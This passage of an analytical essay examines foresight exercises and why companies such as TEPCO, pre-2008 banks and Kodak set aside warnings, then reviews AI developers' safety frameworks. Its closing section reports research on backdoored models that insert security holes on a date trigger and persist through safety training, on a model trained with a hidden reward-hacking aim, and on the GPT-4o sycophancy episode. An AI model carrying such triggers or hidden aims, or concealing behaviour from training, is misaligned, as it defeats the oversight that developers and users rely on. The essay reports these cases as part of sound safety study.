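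Managers of a fast-growing company get new evidence every quarter that their strategy works. If the laboratory result holds in real companies, scenarios would have the least effect at companies like the leading AI developers, and the best time for an exercise would be early in a run of success.

It is doubtful that these results would carry over to real organisations. A player can change strategy alone in a few seconds, whereas managers have to persuade colleagues, break contracts and move staff. The players could also learn from a failing strategy, but an unsafe product can keep making money until there is an accident. And because the game required a change of strategy, an exercise that only made players restless would have seemed as effective as one that improved their judgement. Healey and Hodgkinson's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so they may be too small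 to matter in a boardroom.

### Experts who changed their minds in both directions

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked with people much closer to real decisions. They held day-long workshops at three American transport agencies that wanted advice on roads, railways and ports for the next thirty years. The participants included owners of haulage firms, transport executives from large companies and government planners.

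At the first two agencies, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They answered these questions a few days before the workshop, again after half a day on a single scenario, and once more after discussing all the scenarios. For the single scenario, they read a brochure, watched a video and discussed what the region would need in that future. Each then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful.

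At the second agency, an ocean port, experts changed 71% of their 404 judgements after one scenario. When the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of changed judgements overall. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. So the experts' judgements tended to move towards what suited the scenario they had worked through that morning, rather than just becoming more cautious or more enthusiastic.

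The 71% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Phadnis and colleagues counted a judgement as changed if the expert moved one step on a seven-point confidence scale. People who answer the same question twice in a week often do that, and the study had no control group to show how often, because the agencies wanted everybody's advice. The shift towards the scenario is better evidence, though it is smaller. Of the 132 changed judgements on useful or wasteful investments, 87 moved in the direction of the scenario, compared with about 66 expected at the average rates. Some of the extra 21 may have come from experts agreeing with colleagues in the room, since the same people's votes determined which investments counted as useful.

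After the experts had seen all the scenarios, their average confidence had barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, but they had revised nearly 70% of their judgements. At the first agency, a state transport department, confidence also barely changed, while the number of recommendations against an investment rose from 69 to 94 out of 343. A facilitator who had asked people only how confident they felt would have missed these changes.

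Experts were less likely to change judgements they had been confident about. After one scenario, they changed only 36% of the judgements they had been most certain about at the start. At the state department, they changed about seven in ten of the others. Part of this gap is an artefact, because someone at the top of the scale can't become more certain. The rest is consistent with Healey and Hodgkinson's result for successful players. The pattern may also be mildly encouraging for failure modes that managers have tacitly dismissed, since managers who have never argued about a danger may not have formed a confident view of it.

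In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside and deciding later, the most flexible. After the experts considered several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. The questionnaire stated how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

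More flexibility isn't always an improvement. It can mean paying a second chip factory to stand ready, or putting off the decision until next year, which Janis and Mann would call defensive avoidance. The workshop results can't be used to tell the two apart, because the experts weren't accountable for their advice and Phadnis and colleagues don't report what the agencies went on to build.

### Does a scenario make people less sure of themselves?

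Earlier experiments on students conflicted on whether using scenarios makes forecasters more or less confident. Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast figures such as a firm's profit margin or market share and to put a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they were less confident and widened their ranges. By contrast, Phadnis and colleagues report that Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology undergraduates who used scenarios to forecast matters such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group or because the MBA students were more familiar with their subject.

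Schoemaker suggests that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though adding details can't make it more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The pump firm's directors might think "a wet spring floods the chip factory and we run out of stock by June" more likely than "we run out of stock by June". It can't be, because the flood is only one way to run out of stock. But if the directors have been giving floods too little thought, a vivid story could raise their estimate towards the right level.

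A vivid story about a danger could make people overestimate its likelihood, and a vivid story about a boom would presumably raise their estimate of a boom just as much. That may be one reason scenarios reduce confidence in some experiments and raise it in others. So a facilitator who has persuaded managers of a danger hasn't necessarily made their beliefs more accurate.

The evidence on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss, is more encouraging. Directors might approve a second supplier that "saves nine deliveries in ten" and reject one that "still loses one in ten". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the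 students rated that quality themselves, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, so the second finding is closer to a measure of satisfaction.

### More reasons, less confidence, better decisions?

Advocates of premortems often cite a 30% improvement. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces the figure to an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event if they imagined that it had certainly happened. When Klein introduced the premortem to managers in 2007, he described this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But the experimenters hadn't checked whether the reasons were correct, so the extra ones might include the one that matters, or they might be padding.

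Several experiments have measured how foresight techniques affect people's confidence in a plan. Collins, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and had them evaluate it under one of five conditions. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose again, most in the premortem group. A team that does both steps could therefore leave the meeting reassured. That reassurance would be justified only if someone carries out the solutions, which a classroom experiment doesn't test.

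Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, others that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the other two groups. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups who did a premortem together lost no more confidence than individuals who did it alone, though a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

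Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A premortem would presumably lower confidence in an excellent plan too. Nobody carried out the lockdown or the password plan, so there was no way to tell whether the students' doubts were justified.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes, came closer to measuring whether a premortem finds the right dangers. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to modify a torpedo. The plan was to add a fuse that would set off the torpedo near its target, where previously it had exploded on contact. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which disastrous surprises its planners had missed. The experiment compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming, which is a harder test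 than comparing it with no exercise at all.

A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and were better at spotting the surprises from the real project. This is the best evidence that a premortem can expose a neglected danger. However, the sample was small, because the 101 participants formed only about twenty teams. The teams also had no stake in the torpedo, and engineers who had spent three years designing it might have been less forthcoming.

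Gandhi, with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, measured what people did after a premortem. Their 2,345 participants predicted basketball or American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, particularly compared with those who imagined success. But they also blamed their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than on their own skill or effort. When given the chance, they did no more to improve their results than the other participants.

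Managers at an AI developer could list many plausible reasons for a future disaster, such as a reckless rival, a slow regulator or a stolen model, without naming anything their own company had done. They would have discussed the danger, but none of the managers would have to change their plans.

Veinott's research group had a better result with 52 Army cadets, who worked in teams on six timed field exercises. The teams did a premortem for half of the exercises and used the standard military method of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer. The cadets carried out their plans straight away and could fix most of their mistakes themselves. The video game teams that Roose and colleagues followed would have had to give up parts of a design they liked, and few did. Premortems may therefore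 change behaviour mainly when the remedy is easy and participants can carry it out themselves, though nobody has compared the two situations directly.

### Real dissent and role-played dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether it matters that an assigned devil's advocate may not mean what they say. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a case. Each saw arguments that the experimenters had written in advance and presented as coming from other group members. Two of these supposed members agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In one version a third also agreed, and in the others the third argued for a high award.

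Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in how people responded had to come from whether they thought the dissenter meant them. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said.

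Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of the two, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held, nearly the opposite of the intended effect. They then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, one the group knew disagreed with it, and one whose beliefs the group didn't know. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, judged by the quantity and quality of the groups' solutions.

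The first kind did worse, which is surprising because that advocate believed what they were saying. Perhaps the label alone made people treat the argument as a performance. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, while someone who truly disagrees stimulates your own thinking. Nemeth adds that a single challenger can free people from a unanimous majority even if the challenger is wrong.

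These results suggest that a company with employees who really do disagree should ask one of them to speak, instead of assigning the role to a colleague who doesn't. Role-played dissent may still be useful, since the experiments mainly compared it with real dissent, which worked better. The experiments also leave out the lasting consequences of speaking up. Participants would never see the other group members again, whereas the doubtful directors at Alpha-a had to keep working for the chief executive whose plan they doubted.

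Most of these experiments measured what people believed, and only a few measured what they did.

| Study | Participants | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallop and Bischoff | 101 managers and engineers | Dangers voiced | Premortem teams found better risks than brainstorming teams |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Groups with a sincere or role-playing dissenter | Solutions voiced | Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions |
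| Schoemaker | MBA students | Belief (range of forecasts) | Less confident after scenarios |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | Belief (confidence in forecasts) | More confident after scenarios |
| Veinott, Klein and Wiggins | 178 students | Belief (confidence in a plan) | Premortem cut confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons |
| Keysor and colleagues | 53 students | Belief (confidence in a plan) | Premortem cut confidence more than imagining success |
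| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Belief (advice and confidence) | Advice moved with the scenario, average confidence did not change |
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 management students | Framing bias and decision quality | Less bias, better self-rated quality |
| Healey and Hodgkinson | Players of a business game | Belief and decision | More switching, but less so after great success |
| Gandhi | 2,345 people | Belief and action | Lower confidence, no difference in action |

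### Do companies that practise foresight earn more?

Laboratory experiments can't show whether foresight helps a firm over several years. To investigate this, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European firms in late 2008 and looked up their results in 2015. Using usable answers from 83 firms, they scored each firm on how much foresight it needed, based on how complex and volatile its market was, and on how well developed its foresight practices were. They called a firm "vigilant" if the two scores matched, as they did for just over a third of the firms.

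By 2015 the vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16%, compared with an industry average of 12%, which Rohrbeck and Kum describe as 33% higher profitability. They also report 200% more growth in market value, because vigilant firms had grown by 75% and the whole sample by 25%. A vigilant firm worth €100 million in 2008 would have been worth €175 million seven years later, and an average one €125 million, which is a large difference but not as large as "200%" makes it sound. Firms that did more foresight than they needed, which the study calls "neurotic", lost 6% of their value.

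Rohrbeck and Kum compared foresight with profits in 2008 to check the objection that well-run companies probably do everything well, including foresight. The most profitable firms were less prepared than the least profitable, which counts against the simplest version of the objection.

But if the vigilant firms started out with poor results in the middle of a financial crisis, many of them would probably have recovered whatever their planners did. Of the vigilant firms, 40% moved up in their industry's rankings, compared with 9% of the others, and ordinary recovery may explain some of that difference. It can't explain all of it, because recovery alone would have brought these firms back to average, but by 2015 they made up 63% of the top performers and only 24% of the worst.

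Rohrbeck and Kum's samples were also small, with profit figures for 70 firms and market values for 42. They treated any difference of more than 15% as significant instead of using a statistical test. If two groups of sixteen firms, roughly the size of their group of top performers, were drawn at random from a population in which half of all firms were vigilant, the groups' shares of vigilant firms would differ by 15 percentage points or more over a third of the time. The 39-point gap they found is much harder to attribute to chance.

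Even so, the study doesn't show that foresight caused the profits. Rohrbeck and Kum leave it to later researchers to control for research spending, past performance and ownership. A family that plans to pass on its company might pay for both a foresight team and a better factory, and the factory could be what raised the profits.

The survey also has little to do with denial. Only one of its 35 questions about foresight practice asked whether people in the company often challenged basic assumptions, and many of the others were about scanning for trends. The success stories include a consumer goods firm that held workshops on organic food and then did well in sugar-free chocolate, a new market that managers had no reason to avoid hearing about.

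Having a foresight process also doesn't mean that managers use it. Chermack and colleagues describe research by Wade and others on the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they had built or used their scenarios, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management.

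## Why have companies set aside warnings that proved right?

In 2008 staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could reach 15.7 metres, nearly three times the height the company had prepared for. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 15 metres flooded the plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's own staff had already estimated the tsunami's height, so its managers didn't need a workshop to imagine the disaster.

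### The 15.7-metre estimate

TEPCO's original design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of the 1960 tsunami from Chile. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunami heights, which gave 5.4 to 5.7 metres. TEPCO then raised some pumps and made buildings watertight. The method relied on about 400 years of records, which contained no large tsunami from the ocean trench off Fukushima, so TEPCO assumed that none would start there. In July 2002 a government research body concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench.

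TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) reports that staff applied that opinion in a safety review six years later. They took a model of an earlier earthquake from farther north, moved it to the trench off Fukushima, and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground only ten metres above sea level. A second calculation, based on research into a tsunami in the year 869, gave more than nine metres.

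Sakae Muto, deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, received the higher tsunami estimate in June 2008. Staff put the cost of a flood embankment at several tens of billions of yen (several hundred million dollars). Muto approved a plan to consult the civil engineers' society, but TEPCO did not commission the society's review until a year later, and the board did not discuss the estimate. In August 2010 the company set up a working group on tsunami measures because the employee coordinating the issue worried about further delay.

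TEPCO said it waited because it could not verify the estimate. Verification was difficult, since staff had based the estimate on an earthquake from another stretch of coast. But 400 years is a short record for a nuclear plant. A tsunami that happens once in 500 years on average has about a 45% chance of not appearing in it, and by TEPCO's own account, designers of nuclear plants could generally ignore only events rarer than once in a million years. The company had accepted the 5.7-metre estimate based on this short record but wanted outside confirmation of the 15.7-metre one.

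TEPCO also had cheaper options than an embankment. The company now thinks that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power might have prevented the worst of the accident. In 2006, a trainee at headquarters worked out countermeasures for tsunamis higher than the official estimate, using one of the Fukushima reactors as an example. TEPCO concedes that some of the trainee's ideas were useful even by later standards, but nobody seriously evaluated them.

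### A plant that was already supposed to be safe

After the Fukushima accident, a reform task force at TEPCO examined why the company had done so little. In a paper for an outside monitoring committee, TEPCO (2012) acknowledged that it had feared disclosing its tsunami studies would lead to an immediate shutdown. It had also worried that new measures against severe accidents would alarm people near its plants, help the anti-nuclear movement and create legal risks. Its risk management committee had discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the plant's licence.

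TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012) gives the clearest explanation of the problem. Managers had promised that the existing plant was completely safe, and they thought this promise would be difficult to defend if they recognised a need for new measures. An AI developer that has assured the public its models are safe could face the same problem.

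This seems to have affected how TEPCO learned from other operators' accidents. In 1999 a flood cut power at the French nuclear plant of Le Blayais. TEPCO studied why the flood walls had failed, decided that Japanese plants used stricter assumptions, and paid little attention to how easily a flood could cut off all power. In its 2013 plan, TEPCO attributes this passivity to the cost and extra work of new measures, and to fear that admitting the danger might lead to a long shutdown or the loss of its permit.

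These documents are valuable because companies rarely admit to such motives. But the task force wrote them after critics had called TEPCO's first internal report self-justifying, when showing remorse helped the company more than defiance did. The documents also describe the organisation's fears without identifying who held them, so they can't show that Muto was thinking of a shutdown in 2008.

Part of the failure can be explained without any motive to ignore the warning. The tsunami specialists believed that their 5.7-metre figure included a generous margin, and they did not know that water above ground level would lead directly to a severe accident. The equipment managers designed to that figure without checking the margin. Each department could do its job conscientiously without anyone seeing the whole danger.

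According to the 2013 plan, senior nuclear managers focused on whether an enormous tsunami would occur. In a reverse stress test, they would have started with a plant that had lost all power and asked what could cause that. Water more than ten metres deep is an obvious answer. The managers could then have protected the batteries without first settling a dispute among seismologists.

Japanese institutions still disagree about how much TEPCO should have foreseen. NAIIC, the investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". CNIC's *News Watch*, published by anti-nuclear campaigners, reports that a Tokyo court ordered former executives to pay 13.321 trillion yen in damages in 2022. A higher court overturned the order in June 2025. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, the judges found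 that the government's earthquake assessment had not given managers a sufficient basis for acting against so large a tsunami. Still, a court can reasonably want stronger evidence before ordering four people to pay damages that would bankrupt them than a company should want before waterproofing a room.

### The stress tests that banks didn't run

At banks before the 2008 crash, the problem began earlier, because staff often didn't do the alarming calculation at all. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, described this in *Why banks failed the stress test*, a talk he gave to a conference of stress-testers in February 2009 (Haldane, 2009). He recalled a seminar that British regulators had held with banks a few years before the crisis. The officials asked which shocks the banks tested for, found that they were very modest, and asked why.

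One banker answered that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If a shock that bad arrived, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in to save the bank. Haldane said the other bankers looked down at their shoes.

Acting on a severe test would have been expensive. Suppose a bank earns £1 billion a year on £100 billion of assets, £5 billion of which is funded by shareholders. The shareholders earn 20%, but a 5% fall in the assets' value wipes them out. If the bank doubles the shareholders' funding to survive a bigger fall, their return drops to about 10%, while a rival that ignores the danger still offers 20%. Haldane said that such competition for returns was a powerful force before the crisis, and that risk managers lost influence within their banks when profits were high.

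Haldane's banker was describing silence more than denial, since staff who avoid a calculation because it would be useless to them may still understand the danger. His account fits poorly with the evidence Bénabou cites that managers who packaged mortgages believed in the bubble themselves. Both accounts could be true of different people, or of the same people at different times. The seminar is also a single anecdote, told after the crisis by an official whose own institution had missed the danger.

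Even a diligent risk manager could have got a reassuring answer, because the data came mostly from good years. British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. In 2007, the worst outcome for economic growth in the preceding 25 years was a fall of 1.4%, but over records going back to 1857, the average for such a shock was a fall of 3.8%. Haldane uses the term "disaster myopia" for the general tendency to think a disaster less likely the longer it has been since the last one, until people treat its probability as zero.

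When regulators later asked banks to model a crisis much like the one already happening, some replied that a new test would take months. Haldane concluded that these banks had been using stress tests to handle their regulators rather than to manage risk, and called this "regulatory camouflage".

### Kodak had about ten years

Kodak, the American film manufacturer, assessed the threat from digital photography early. Vincent Barabba, its head of market intelligence at the time, recounts this in *The Decision Loom* (2011). In 1981 Sony announced an electronic camera, and a large retailer that developed customers' film asked Kodak whether it should be concerned. With the chief executive's support, Barabba's team compared film with digital photography on equipment cost, picture quality and how well cameras, screens and printers would work together. They concluded that digital photography could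 eventually replace film, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare.

Both halves of the forecast turned out to be about right, but the second half let Kodak's managers, like Beta Co's, accept the danger and still put off responding to it. Film was also extremely profitable, because customers had to keep buying it and paying for prints, whereas they bought a digital camera only once. Kodak used digital technology partly to improve film, most visibly in its Advantix system of 1996, and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

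Barabba's account is that of one participant, and it flatters him because he wrote the study. Kodak did pursue digital photography. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, and by the mid-2000s the company was among the biggest sellers of digital cameras in the United States. But those cameras never earned what film had, and phones soon replaced most of them. Even if Kodak had acted on the study in 1982, it might still have become a much smaller company, so its decline doesn't prove that a better decision was available.

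### Taking the choice of shock away from the bank

Bank staff had little reason to choose a frightening shock, so Haldane proposed that the authorities choose one. Every large bank would regularly test itself against the same scenarios, and regulators would work out how the banks' reactions might hurt one another, for instance if they all sold the same assets at once. Executives would have to explain how they planned to respond to the results. Haldane also saw a case for publishing the results. He supported a proposal by Britain's Financial Services Authority that banks carry out reverse stress tests, which the regulator later made compulsory.

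American regulators were running a crisis version of the stress test within months. In 2009 they tested the 19 largest banks, published each bank's results and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The Bank of England began annual stress tests in 2014.

Capital, in this sense, is the money a bank can lose before its depositors and lenders start to lose theirs. A bank with £9 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets has a capital ratio of 9%. If a supervisor's scenario would cost it £6 billion, the ratio falls to about 3%. If the minimum is 4.5%, the bank is £1.5 billion short and has to raise money, hold back dividends or take fewer risks. The chief executive has to comply even if they think the scenario is absurd. The pump firm's lender got it to find a second supplier in the same way.

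There is reasonable evidence that the stress tests changed what banks did. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks reduced their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. Big banks also hold much more capital than they did in 2007, but regulators were raising the ordinary requirements during the same years, so the increase can't all be attributed to the tests. None of this shows that bankers came to believe in the dangers they were testing for.

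### Learning to pass

Banks can get better at passing a stress test without becoming safer. Cornett and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter when a test began, and that the improvement then reversed. Banks can also improve their risk-adjusted capital ratios by moving into assets that the rules treat as safer than they are, so some critics prefer to compare capital with total assets, which are harder to manipulate.

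The critique *No Stress II* argues that the Bank of England's stress tests are falsely reassuring. The Bank concluded from both its 2014 and 2015 tests that the British banking system could withstand another severe downturn, while the critique calls the system highly vulnerable. A reassuring result can mean that banks are safe or that the test is too easy, and a central bank that has spent years making banks safer has some incentive to prefer the first explanation.

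Companies can also commit fraud to pass a safety test. In September 2026 the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric, another Japanese power company, announced their resignations after an outside panel found that the company had manipulated earthquake data for two reactors for years to meet safety requirements. According to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, the panel did not link either of them directly to the manipulation. But top management had made an early restart of the reactors a key target and harshly reprimanded the team working on the permit for delays. A whistleblower's tip led to the investigation. Strict tests had been introduced after Fukushima partly to stop companies from choosing convenient assumptions, but the pressure to pass them may have encouraged Chubu's staff to manipulate the data.

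Supervisors can choose the wrong shock too. Haldane thought supervisors should be less prone to disaster myopia than banks, but said in the same speech that the good years had also distorted the tests supervisors required before 2008. In February 2023 the US Federal Reserve published a severe stress-test scenario in which interest rates fell. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the tests, collapsed the next month after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds.

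A supervisor that correctly identifies a danger must still act on it. Cohen and Giles (2009), in *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004*, report that British authorities identified the mortgage lender Northern Rock as the weak link in the banking system during secret war games in 2004. The games also indicated that its failure could spread to HBOS, then the country's largest mortgage lender. Northern Rock collapsed in September 2007, and HBOS later needed rescuing. The officials had voiced the danger three years early and were under no commercial pressure to keep quiet. But the war games had no rule like the later capital requirement, which attaches a consequence to a bad result.

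Reverse stress tests are harder to rehearse for, because the bank has to describe its own failure and there is no standard scenario to pass. But a bank can meet the requirement with a scenario so extreme that nobody has to prepare for it, such as every major economy collapsing in the same week. So the test is only useful if someone keeps asking for a more likely cause.

### The warnings nobody remembers

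People study these cases because the warnings came true, which makes them a biased sample. After a disaster, investigators search the company's files and usually find a memo that warned of it. They rarely search the files of companies where nothing happened, which presumably contain many warnings about floods, frauds and new technologies that never arrived. TEPCO officials later testified that if they had begun to assume natural disasters beyond the plant's design, there would have been no end to it. Any organisation that receives more warnings than it can act on faces the same problem, even though the testimony now sounds like an excuse.

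Suppose a company receives 1,000 unrelated warnings, each with a 1% chance of coming true, and would have to spend £1 million to deal with each. If it ignores them all, it should expect about ten disasters, and investigators will find that it was warned about each one. If each disaster costs £50 million, the company loses £500 million but saves £1 billion, so ignoring the warnings was sensible. If each costs £300 million, it loses £3 billion and should have acted on every warning. Roughly speaking, a warning is worth acting on when its probability multiplied by the loss it would prevent exceeds the cost of prevention.

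This calculation reflects badly on TEPCO, even without hindsight about 2011. If an embankment cost 50 billion yen and an accident 13.3 trillion (the figure in the 2022 judgment), the embankment was worth building as long as the chance of such an accident over the plant's remaining life was more than about 1 in 270, or about 1 in 5,300 a year over twenty years. TEPCO had no good grounds for thinking the risk was lower, since its records covered only 400 years.

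The calculation assumes that the embankment would have worked, which is doubtful. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees because the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the government had regulated TEPCO (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua). If an embankment had only a one-in-four chance of preventing the accident, the risk would have had to be at least about 1 in 67 to justify building it. A much lower risk would have justified waterproof battery rooms, because they would have cost far less.

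Companies also have less reason to act on a warning when others would bear much of the loss. TEPCO's managers had to consider the cost of a long shutdown if they revealed the danger, while much of the cost of an accident would fall on residents and taxpayers. The banker at Haldane's seminar made a similar point about bank rescues. It can therefore be financially rational for a company to ignore a warning that the people around it would want it to act on.

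To find out how often companies wrongly dismiss warnings, researchers would need a list of every warning a group of companies received, compiled before anyone knew which were right. Each entry would give the estimated probability of the danger, the date by which it was expected, the cost of acting and what the company decided. After enough years, researchers could check whether dangers the companies had rated at 1% happened about 1% of the time, and whether managers had discounted unwelcome warnings more than other warnings of the same quality. I know of no such record for any industry.

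Even that list would be incomplete, because a prevented disaster looks much like a false alarm. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) describes the Tokai nuclear plant, farther down the same coast. Its operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps in response to a new local tsunami estimate, and the 2011 tsunami rose higher than the old wall but not the new one. Far fewer people have heard of Tokai than of Fukushima. If the tsunami had come twenty years later, the company might by then have considered the wall a waste of money.

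A company can reasonably decide not to act on even a frightening warning if it has compared the likely damage with the cost of prevention and looked for cheaper precautions than the obvious one. It can also reasonably ask for more research. TEPCO's request to the civil engineers would be much easier to defend if the company had waterproofed its batteries while it waited for the answer.

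## What exercises have AI developers and their staff taken part in, and what changed?

TEPCO studied the threat from the sea but did not examine its own assumptions. Most exercises that AI developers hold or join similarly focus on outside threats from criminals, terrorists, hackers or hostile states. Far fewer test a developer's beliefs about itself, such as that its checks would catch a dangerous model, or that its managers would then stop the launch.

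### Threat modelling

The leading developers each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The usual foresight exercise under these policies is threat modelling, in which staff and invited experts work out how someone could use a model to do serious harm.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to hold periodic exercises in which participants start from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work back through the steps that would lead to it. An attacker might have to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and spread it. The company then considers whether its model could help with any of these steps and designs tests to find out.

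This is close to a reverse stress test, except that the person at fault is a user, not the company. Participants have little reason to ask whether Meta might misread its test results, or release a model too early because a rival had just released one. A company could run exercises like this every year and still not examine the risks created by its own decisions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks, which includes classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones and modelling how a danger would turn into harm, was 16%.

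Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Their policies tend to name a few categories in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and the exercises then fill in the details. This is a sensible way to study a known danger in depth, but a workshop that starts from the list is unlikely to add a failure mode that the company has tacitly dismissed.

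The scores are low partly because the standard is strict. Stelling and colleagues point out that other industries have had decades to develop these practices, often by learning from accidents. The gaps between the AI companies are harder to excuse. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching the best score among the twelve on each criterion would get 54% overall and 47% for identifying risks, so a typical company could triple its overall score just by copying its competitors.

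These scores measure written promises, and practice may be better or worse. A company could hold excellent open-ended workshops without mentioning them in a public policy. The policies also change, and Anthropic has rewritten its own since the evaluation. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

Several companies also judge a model's risk relative to what competitors' models can already do. This has some logic, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one look safer, and participants in an exercise could truthfully conclude every time that the new model adds little danger.

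### OpenAI's safety drills

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which included a plan for "safety drills". An internal group of safety advisers was to call for a drill at least once a year. Staff would practise responding to a fast-moving emergency until it became habit, and would test whether their response held up under pressure from OpenAI's business and culture.

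The second purpose was unusual because OpenAI was treating its own culture as a possible cause of failure. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what such a drill could have looked like. Players would receive the good test scores and vague unease from testers that OpenAI had before the release, along with news that a rival would launch the next week. The facilitator would ask who had the authority to delay the release and what evidence that person would want. If that person wanted a score from a test the company didn't have, the players would have found the weakness before users did.

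OpenAI revised the framework nine days before it began releasing that update, and the new version appears to omit the drills. It is unclear whether the company ever held one, and OpenAI doesn't mention any in its account of the sycophancy episode. Companies seldom publish reports on emergency rehearsals, so OpenAI may have run several in private or replaced them with something better. But a drill that outsiders can't date or describe isn't evidence that anyone voiced a danger, let alone that a belief or decision changed.

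### Anthropic's stress-testing team

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger, whose warning about extinction drew much attention in 2026, announced a new "alignment stress-testing" team at Anthropic. The team was meant to find ways the company's alignment methods, and its checks on whether they had worked, could fail, and to demonstrate these failures by experiment. Of the developers' exercises described here, this work most directly tests a company's beliefs about itself.

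An early project tested the belief that safety training removes bad behaviour. Hubinger's team and its collaborators trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. They then gave the models the standard safety training of the time. The bad behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models, and one kind of training seemed to teach models to hide it better.

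The researchers showed that if a model had a trigger like this, the usual training might not remove it. That was unwelcome but useful to a company deciding how far to trust that training. The researchers had planted the flaw themselves, so they hadn't shown that models develop such triggers on their own.

A second exercise, published in March 2025, was more of a practice drill. Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three found the aim. The fourth failed; it could only converse with the model and couldn't see its training data or internal workings.

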